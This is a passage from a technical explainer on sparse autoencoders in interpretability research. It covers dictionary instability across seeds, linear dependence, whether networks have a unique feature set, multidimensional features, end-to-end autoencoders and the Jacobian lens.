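With a second latent, the general latent no longer has to tilt, but absorption becomes possible. In this example, the general latent either points in the wrong direction or fails to activate on some inputs where it should, unless something other than reconstruction and sparsity selects the intended dictionary. Widening dictionaries until hedging disappears is therefore unlikely to recover the intended features.

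The limit on active latents can cause mixing even when the dictionary has the right width. Song and colleagues generated data from 40 directions, with eight active at a time, and trained TopK autoencoders with limits from 2 to 16. The match with the true directions was best at 8. It worsened sharply at lower limits, where the autoencoder had to merge or ignore features, and more gradually at higher ones. They suggest setting the limit 20–50% above the best guess when the true number of active features is uncertain.

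The evidence for that advice is weak. The data had only eight dimensions, so any eight linearly independent directions can reconstruct every activation with eight coefficients. No uniqueness theorem applies, so the peak at 8 must come from how training behaved. Paulo and Belrose's observation that overlap falls as k rises gives the advice some support, but only for limits that are too high.

### Attempts to improve stability

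One approach trains two autoencoders together and forces them to align. Song and colleagues object that this reduces the inconsistency without addressing its cause. Training them this way also makes agreement between the two autoencoders useless as evidence, since the training objective requires it.

*Archetypal* autoencoders, from Fel and co-authors, restrict every dictionary direction to the convex hull of the data, the set of weighted averages of actual activations. Nelson and colleagues report that this improved stability as measured by cosine, while Song and colleagues warn that it may limit what the dictionary can represent. The restriction can also exclude the true feature directions. In the example of two features that always occur together with values between 1 and 2, the hull contains the wrong directions, (2, 1) and (1, 2), but neither of the true ones.

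The ordered autoencoder of Wang and colleagues did very well on synthetic data but was less successful on a language model. They trained it on Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 latents and compared it with Matryoshka autoencoders at similar reconstruction error. The ordered autoencoder's latents had a more consistent order, and the early ones were more stable. But its advantage over the Matryoshka version with random groups disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, and its average stability over the whole dictionary was lower.

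Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in three steps. The first allows negative coefficients. A TopK latent normally can't be negative, so a dictionary often uses two latents for the opposite directions w and −w. The second adds the penalty that pushes groups of active latents towards the isometry condition. The third replaces the single encoder pass with five refinement steps.

They measured the consistency of the codes as well as the dictionaries. After matching latents between two runs, they divided the number active in both runs by the number active in either. The table shows this overlap and the mean decoder cosine for dictionaries of 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions.

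| Autoencoder | Synthetic: decoder cosine | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia-160M: decoder cosine | Pythia-160M: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| And the isometry penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| And five encoder steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The TopK result for Pythia-160M is close to Song and colleagues' 0.82, but the overlap of 0.40 makes it much less reassuring. With 40 latents active per input, the two runs shared only about 23 of them. A researcher who used the active latents to explain a particular output could therefore get quite different explanations from two dictionaries that seem similar.

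Allowing negative coefficients was the most useful change on Pythia-160M. It raised the agreement to about 31 of 40 but slightly increased the reconstruction error. The gain was larger on synthetic data, partly because the true coefficients there could be negative. An ordinary TopK dictionary would have needed 8,192 latents to cover both signs of 4,096 directions.

The isometry penalty lowered the agreement between the encoders' codes on Pythia-160M. But it raised the overlap between runs from 0.40 to 0.47 when a separate algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, coded the activations using the learned dictionaries. This algorithm builds a sparse code by adding one direction at a time. The penalty seems to have made the sparse codes better determined without making the encoder find them more consistently.

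The refined encoder gave nearly perfect agreement on synthetic data but the worst agreement on Pythia-160M, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error there. Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to optimisation, since the encoder is flexible enough in principle. The poor agreement could also mean that real activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions, in which case different approximations might be about equally good.

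### What linear dependence explains

Linear dependence alone cannot explain why dictionaries are unstable. In Nelson and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the true dictionary always had 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with a null space of 3,328 dimensions, yet agreement between runs ranged from poor to nearly perfect, depending on the autoencoder. Absorption, composition and hedging can occur even when the true directions are orthogonal.

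Small dependent groups are a more plausible cause. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this using 100 synthetic directions in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty are generic, and the other 20 lie in a single plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the generic directions almost perfectly but failed to recover the ones in the plane.

Both groups are linearly dependent, but they differ in spark, the size of the smallest dependent subset. The spark of the generic directions is 33, well above the 16 it must exceed for codes with eight active features to be unique. In the plane, any three directions are dependent. When several features in the plane are active together, many pairs of directions can rebuild their combined contribution, so each run can learn a different set of directions, though all the runs share the same plane.

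If only one feature in the plane is active, its contribution lies along its own direction. This probably explains why, in a further test in the paper, grouping inputs with just one active unstable feature partly recovered the true directions.

Something similar may happen in language models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same study, latents that varied between seeds contributed little to reconstruction and lay in low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that often fewer than half of the latents persist across seeds, while broader clusters of related meanings may be more consistent. In the synthetic test, small dependent groups were enough to produce this pattern. They may not cause most of the instability in real dictionaries, because rare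 latents could also be unstable for lack of examples.

To measure the effect of the amount of training data, Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's rule to decide which latents were shared.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
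|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies its limit on average over a batch of inputs. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, whatever the cosines. Most latents have a recognisable partner early on, but their directions keep moving towards the reference as the data increase. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 million tokens, so a low error is not evidence that the directions have settled. More data did not consistently reduce absorption or raise the scores for how well a language model could describe the latents.

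These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs the paper gives as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same initial weights. The smaller budgets may also have meant fewer training updates, in which case part of the improvement could come from longer optimisation.

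Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to optimisation. The loss of a sparse autoencoder is nonconvex, so different starting points can lead to different local optima. Their runs used the same data in the same order, so the data cannot have caused the difference, though more data might have reduced it. Local optima also occur in dictionary learning when the true directions form a basis, so they do not require linear dependence. But when small groups of directions in a dictionary are linearly dependent, many solutions are nearly equivalent, so the starting weights have more influence over the result.

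## Is there a single true set of features?

Dictionaries that disagree might be imperfect estimates of one true set of features, or there might be no such set. A layer has a single true set only if three conditions hold. First, the activations must be sparse sums h = Wx of fixed directions, the columns of W. Second, any other directions that describe the activations equally well must be the same ones, apart from order, sign and scale. Third, later layers must compute with the coefficients x. The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries concern only the second condition. They assume the first and don't cover the third.

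### One dictionary or many

The best argument for a single dictionary comes from a prediction that could have failed. If activations are sparse sums of meaningful directions, a method that looks only for sparse structure should find directions that people can interpret. Many latents in sparse autoencoders are interpretable, even though the training loss has no term for meaning. If the sets of features that are active together also vary enough across inputs, only one dictionary fits the data.

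This success supports a weak hypothesis, that networks represent many properties as directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* is that every variable in a network's computation is a direction, and that each has a single meaning a person can understand. If this is true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole network, and researchers could check a model's safety by reading through it. Finding thousands of interpretable directions doesn't establish the strong hypothesis, because the search would miss any variables that don't have this form.

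There are several reasons to doubt that a network has a single true set of features. Concepts have no obvious natural level of detail. "Dog" could be one feature or a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" could have its own direction or not. Sparsity alone can't determine the right level, because a dictionary with one latent for every training activation would reconstruct the training data perfectly with a single active latent each time. Some variables may also have no meaning in terms of the input, like a loop counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows the program. Other knowledge may not be stored in a variable at all. For example, a chess program can rank one move above another by searching many positions, without storing a reason for the ranking anywhere. It is unclear whether language models do anything similar within a single forward pass.

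Leask and colleagues concluded from dictionaries of different widths that autoencoders do not find canonical units. On this view, researchers should choose a dictionary for its purpose. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Makelov and co-authors that fits this view. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences with the name of the indirect object, a task whose relevant attributes were known from earlier work. For each attribute value, the researchers took the difference between the mean activation with that value and the overall mean as a direction. This supervised dictionary passed three tests:

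- Reconstructing activations from it preserved the model's behaviour on the task.
- Removing its part of the activation removed that behaviour.
- Editing two latents had nearly the same effect as inserting the activation from a different sentence.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences came close to this standard, while those trained on general text did worse on every test. The comparison is partly confounded because the general autoencoders received less tuning. Even without that problem, it would show only that some dictionaries are better for a given task. The network could still have its own variables, which a dictionary could match or fail to match.

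### Coloured shapes in two dictionaries

Take a smaller version of Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes. Let r, b, s and c be orthonormal directions for red, blue, square and circle, with one object in each input. A *factored* dictionary contains these four directions. A *composed* dictionary contains the four possible activations, r + s, r + c, b + s and b + c, which are again linearly dependent:

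(r + s) + (b + c) = (r + c) + (b + s).

Both dictionaries rebuild all four activations exactly, but the composed one is again sparser, with one active latent per input instead of two. If we wanted the fewest directions rather than the greatest sparsity, we could start from the mean activation and add or subtract (r − b)/2 for colour and (s − c)/2 for shape. This takes only two directions, but both are active on every input.

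The network's next layer could use either the factored or the composed features. A neuron that computes ReLU(⟨r, h⟩) outputs 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, whatever their shape. It depends on one factored feature, red, or on two composed features, red square and red circle. With 100 shapes, it would depend on 100 composed features. A single composed feature, red square, completely describes a neuron that computes ReLU(⟨r + s, h⟩ − 1). This neuron outputs 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else, because the inner product is 2 for the red square, 1 for the red circle and the blue square, and 0 for the blue circle.

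Suppose two networks are identical up to this layer, but the next layer uses only colours and shapes in one network and only particular combinations of them in the other. Both networks have the same activations at this layer, so any method that uses only these activations must return the same dictionary for both. If a network's features are the variables it computes with, that dictionary is wrong for at least one of the networks, and neither more data nor a better sparsity penalty can fix this.

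More varied inputs could change which dictionary fits. If colours varied in strength, the activation might be 2r + s, which no combination of the composed directions can produce, because each of them contains equal amounts of colour and shape. The factored dictionary would then reconstruct activations better for both networks, so we still could not use reconstruction to determine which features either network uses.

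We can translate between the two descriptions, since adding the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the effect of "red", and it may be useful to study a network at more than one level of detail. But this doesn't show that the choice between them hardly matters, because we can also describe every activation exactly in terms of individual neurons, and that description is still hard to understand. If we need to examine later layers to find a helpful translation, then we are using those layers to identify the features.

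A successful probe doesn't settle the question either. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable random one-layer networks make every pairwise combination of sparse binary features linearly readable. A probe for "red and square" can therefore succeed in a network that never learned to use that combination.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers distinguish *features of the activations*, which give a short description of the data at one layer, from *features of the model*, which give a simple account of how the network computes. Such an account might have few connections between the features of successive layers.

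Even in a tiny network, the directions that describe a layer's activations most sparsely can differ from the direction that determines the output. Suppose a layer turns a number x into two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum, |x|. An input of 3 gives the activation (3, 0), and an input of −3 gives (0, 3). All activations lie along the two axes, so a sparse dictionary finds (1, 0) and (0, 1), with one latent active at a time. The output depends only on the inner product with (1, 1), and no activation points in that direction. Someone who studied only the activations would find the positive and negative parts of x but would have no reason to single out their sum.

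Activations can also contain structure that the network doesn't use. If a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, its activations will reflect that curve even if the network doesn't use the relationship between the numbers. A dictionary may then use many latents to represent the curve. A researcher could test whether the network relies on the curve by moving the activations off it, but would first have to suspect that it doesn't.

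### Animals and attributes

A network could use both descriptions, rather than only one as in the coloured shapes example. Suppose a language model has 1,000 animal features, each with its own direction and rarely active. These directions all lie in the 50-dimensional subspace spanned by 50 attribute directions, for properties such as size and furriness. Some circuits use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others use attributes, for instance to predict that people with allergies will have trouble near a furry animal. Circuits unrelated to animals, such as those about houses, also use the size attribute.

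The researcher who devised this example wanted to separate assumptions that people often run together. Each feature here is a single number, and a linear readout can recover it approximately. It may seem to follow that the activation is the sum of all the feature directions weighted by those numbers, but it doesn't. Let F contain the animal directions and a their values, and let P contain the attribute directions and p their values. Then h = Fa and also h = Pp, so

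Fa + Pp = 2h.

A dictionary with all 1,050 directions can rebuild h from the animals alone, from the attributes alone, or from both with their coefficients halved. The circuits read the full coefficients (a, p), but these would give 2h instead of h. The first two codes are (a, 0) and (0, p), and their difference, (a, −p), lies in the null space of the combined dictionary.

Each choice of dictionary makes some circuits look complicated. With the animal dictionary, a circuit that reads size connects to as many as 1,000 animals. With the attribute dictionary, a circuit about elephants connects to 50 attributes. With half of each, the elephant circuit seems to get half its input from "elephant" and half from the attributes.

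One objection is that the attributes are the real features and "elephant" is only shorthand for a sum of them. A model that represents animals this way could not tell an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. The reply is that some of these sums have their own circuits, which are hard to recognise in a description that mentions only attributes. The objection's reasoning would also imply that neurons are the real features, since every direction is a sum of neurons.

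The model can still represent an animal with modified attributes, within limits. Suppose the unit-length rabbit direction has a component of 0.6 along the unit-length "cute" direction, and the activation is the rabbit direction plus 0.2 times the "cute" direction. The readout is 0.8 for "cute" and 1.12 for "rabbit", so circuits about rabbits still respond. The shortest code for this input would use the coefficients 1 and 0.2, which differ from both readouts. The model can't give a rabbit an arbitrary set of attributes, but random directions in 50 dimensions wouldn't allow that either, because only about seven features could be active before cross-talk became too large.

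The attributes are not sparse, since every animal has a size, so we can't rely on sparse recovery to find the right code in this overcomplete dictionary. Even a perfect encoder could not return (a, p) as the code, because those coefficients reconstruct 2h instead of h.

Another objection is that later training could leave the model with no single elephant feature. If the model learned a new attribute, such as the Scrabble score of an animal's name, new circuits might read the old elephant sum plus this attribute, while old circuits kept reading the old sum. The example's author replied that ordinary feature directions can also move during training, and that a good tool should report two related features instead of merging them.

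The author also suggested a version in which each animal has an additional random part, a kind of label, in 50 further dimensions, and expected the same problem there but had not checked. This version is weaker because the labels and attributes together add up to h with nothing counted twice, so they can serve as an ordinary dictionary. The problem returns only if circuits read the whole elephant direction and not just its label.

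Nobody has shown that a language model stores animals in this way. The closest result in a trained network is Prieto and colleagues' map of American cities, where many sparse labels also lay in a small subspace. However, that network seemed to compute mainly with the coordinates. The thought experiment still shows that linear readouts alone don't imply an additive dictionary.

### Features with more than one dimension

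Single directions may also be the wrong form for some features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and co-authors on language models that represent days, months and years as circles, each in a two-dimensional subspace. Replacing the part of an activation that lies in such a subspace changed the models' answers on two simple tasks.

To include multidimensional features, we can give feature i a list of values zᵢ and a matrix Wᵢ with one column for each value. The activation is then the sum of the terms Wᵢzᵢ. The columns of Wᵢ span the feature's subspace, but the choice of columns is arbitrary because any other basis of that subspace works equally well. Two training runs could therefore both find the correct subspace but use entirely different directions to span it.

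A sparse autoencoder has to divide such a feature into separate latents. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a unit circle, and the dictionary has m evenly spaced directions with one active at a time. The worst-placed points are at an angle of π/m from the nearest direction, so their squared error is sin²(π/m), which is 0.067 for 12 latents and 0.017 for 24. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, so a wider dictionary always looks better. If two latents can be active, the three directions at 120° are enough to rebuild every point with nonnegative coefficients. In both cases, rotating the whole dictionary by any angle works equally well, so we can learn little about the network from the number and position of the latents.

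Shi and colleagues mention a similar case in a language model that tracks its position in a line of text and represents that position along a curve. Dictionary latents cut the curve into pieces. The network might also treat the curve as pieces, with smaller ones where its later computation needs more precision. An autoencoder's pieces need not match the network's, because it places its latents according to how the activations are distributed.

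Researchers still dispute whether the circles are features in their own right, because correlated one-dimensional features can also form a circle, as the months did in Prieto and colleagues' network. Replacing everything in the subspace can't settle this because it changes both the circle and the separate day directions. A better test might be whether the network computes "two days later" with the same rotation from every starting day. If it does, the angle is probably a variable in the computation. If each day needs its own rule, seven separate day directions may be the better description.

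### Judging directions by their effects

If later layers determine which features are real, dictionaries could be trained on how their reconstructions affect the rest of the model. Shi and colleagues describe *end-to-end* autoencoders, developed by Braun and co-authors (2024), which do this. During training, the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation, and the loss measures how far this shifts the model's output probabilities. Some versions also penalise errors in the activations of later layers.

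The training objective affects which directions receive latents. In one case, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, while an end-to-end version that also matched later activations used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely affected the output, so most of the 593 latents described variation that the model hardly used. With the same number of active latents, the end-to-end version also increased the model's loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary autoencoder did.

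However, autoencoders trained only to match the network's outputs did not learn a unique dictionary. Different seeds produced different latents, and the reconstructions led to the outputs through different paths in the later layers. Matching outputs can rule out directions that don't affect them, but it can't distinguish between sets of directions that produce the same outputs.

Gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in an activation, give more specific information. In the |x| example, the gradient with respect to the two neurons is (1, 1) for every input, which is the direction the network uses. In a larger network, the gradient depends on the input, and later layers read many directions. Each feedforward layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that read from a 768-dimensional stream, so the directions they read are also linearly dependent. A switched-off neuron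 has a gradient of zero, even if a larger change would switch it on.

*Transcoders* model a layer's computation by using sparse latents to predict the layer's output from its input. They include more of the computation than an ordinary autoencoder, but they can still reproduce structure in the data that the network does not use. For example, if a layer only rotates a plane, and the data happen to lie on a curve in that plane, a transcoder may divide the curve into pieces and predict each rotated piece separately.

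The most direct alternative is to decompose the weights. A weight matrix M can be written as a sum of simple components uᵢvᵢᵀ, each of which reads the activation along vᵢ and writes along uᵢ. In the animal example, this could reveal both the circuits that read "elephant" and those that read "size", without requiring both sets of features to add up to the activation. But a matrix has many such decompositions. For example, the 2-by-2 identity matrix is the sum of wwᵀ over the two vectors w in any orthonormal basis of the plane. Weight decomposition therefore needs its own assumption, such as that each input uses only a few components.

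Nonlinear functions remove some of this freedom. The output of ReLU(⟨v, h⟩) bends where ⟨v, h⟩ = 0, which determines the direction of v up to sign. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem showing that the directions in a sum of such functions can be recovered from noisy measurements of its output, even when the directions outnumber the dimensions. In a trained network, the weights already give the directions that neurons read, but one neuron may take part in several computations, and the theorem does not show how to separate them. According to Shi and colleagues, demonstrations of weight decomposition remain smaller than those of activation dictionaries.

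### Directions defined by what a model might say

Shi and colleagues treat features as something to estimate. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead define one direction for each token in a model's vocabulary, based on the direction's average effect on the output. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses the derivatives of the final layer's activations, at the current and later positions in the text, with respect to the activation at an earlier layer. Averaging these derivatives over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J, and multiplying J by the language-model head gives one vector per token. The inner product of h with the vector for "lightning" estimates how strongly h disposes the model to output "lightning", now or later, in an average context.

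These vectors outnumber the dimensions and may span the whole space, so an activation can be decomposed into them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of nonnegative combinations of at most k of the vectors. They usually set k no higher than 25 and acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. If the vectors span the space, removing the limit and allowing negative coefficients would put every activation in the J-space.

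Researchers tested how much the J-space matters in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about it, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into two parts: a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, which is the J-space part, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

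In the main experiment, the model was asked to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, its choice was replaced in the activation with another item. A swap succeeded if the new item became one of the model's five most likely outputs.

| Vectors used for the swap | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
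| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

All the changes were the same size, so the remainder's greater share of the variance can't explain the result. When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens readouts at their original values, the remainder had no effect. A small part of the concept vector therefore accounted for nearly all of the vector's influence on the answer.

Some of this follows from the definition of J-lens vectors, which are the directions with the largest average influence on what the model says. In a more informative test, the researchers added the "lightning" vector to the activations for the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but not before. The vector therefore seems to make the concept available for the model to report, rather than only pushing it to say the word immediately.

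The swaps with J-lens vectors involve two vectors at a time. Two vectors that point along different lines are linearly independent, so their coefficients are unique if the part of the activation orthogonal to both is left unchanged. But other J-lens vectors also have components in the plane that these two span, so the swap changes their readouts too.

No one seems to have published an independent replication of these results. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the J-lens on an open model but does not test the variance or swap figures.

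The J-lens vectors come from a fixed calculation, not from training with a random seed, so two researchers who use the same model, prompts and averaging method will get the same vectors. But they agree because they have chosen the same definition. The vocabulary determines the number of directions, and concepts that take several tokens have no vector in the basic method. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that if activations are sparse sums of features, the J-lens vectors would be a minority of the feature directions. Their experiments do not test whether the larger set exists or is unique.

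### Which claims need a unique dictionary?

Many useful claims about features do not depend on a unique dictionary. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, from a feature's presence in an activation to its role in an explanation of the computation. In their account, evidence for a later level need not establish all the earlier ones. The last column below is an addition to their scheme and shows whether each claim requires a unique dictionary.

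| Claim | What it requires | Unique dictionary needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the activation than without it | No |
| Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers its value to a stated accuracy | No |
| Identification | Activations determine its direction, up to order, sign and scale | Yes, at least for that direction |
| Functional substitution | Replacing activations with their reconstructions preserves behaviour | No |
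| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Only if the change depends on its coefficient |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts results it was not fitted to | Not for prediction, but yes for ruling out rival explanations |

A feature can be easy to read without being important. Shi and colleagues describe a study that found individual neurons in the Pythia models that detect French text. Removing one such neuron increased the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Replacing activations with their reconstructions and checking whether the model behaves the same also gives little evidence that a set of features is unique, because the neuron axes reconstruct every activation perfectly and so pass this test.

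Good scores on several common evaluations can't show that training an autoencoder has found the network's own directions. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well on these evaluations as fully trained ones.

Whether a causal claim needs a unique decomposition depends on the intervention. Adding a fixed vector to an activation requires no dictionary, but subtracting a feature's contribution requires knowing its coefficient.

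Rival explanations may agree for a long time before a test separates them. For example, the composed and factored accounts of the coloured shapes make the same predictions for all four objects, but they could differ on an activation that contains red but no shape, or twice as much red as square. If two accounts agreed on every intervention anyone could make, it is hard to see what further fact would make only one of them true, though we might still prefer the simpler one.

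Claims about completeness depend most on the strong feature hypothesis. If no latent in a dictionary represents deception, we can conclude that the model has no deception feature only if we know that the dictionary is complete and that the model would represent deception as a direction. We don't know either of these for any language model. A missing latent is weak evidence that the feature is absent, since another training run on the same activations might have learned that latent.
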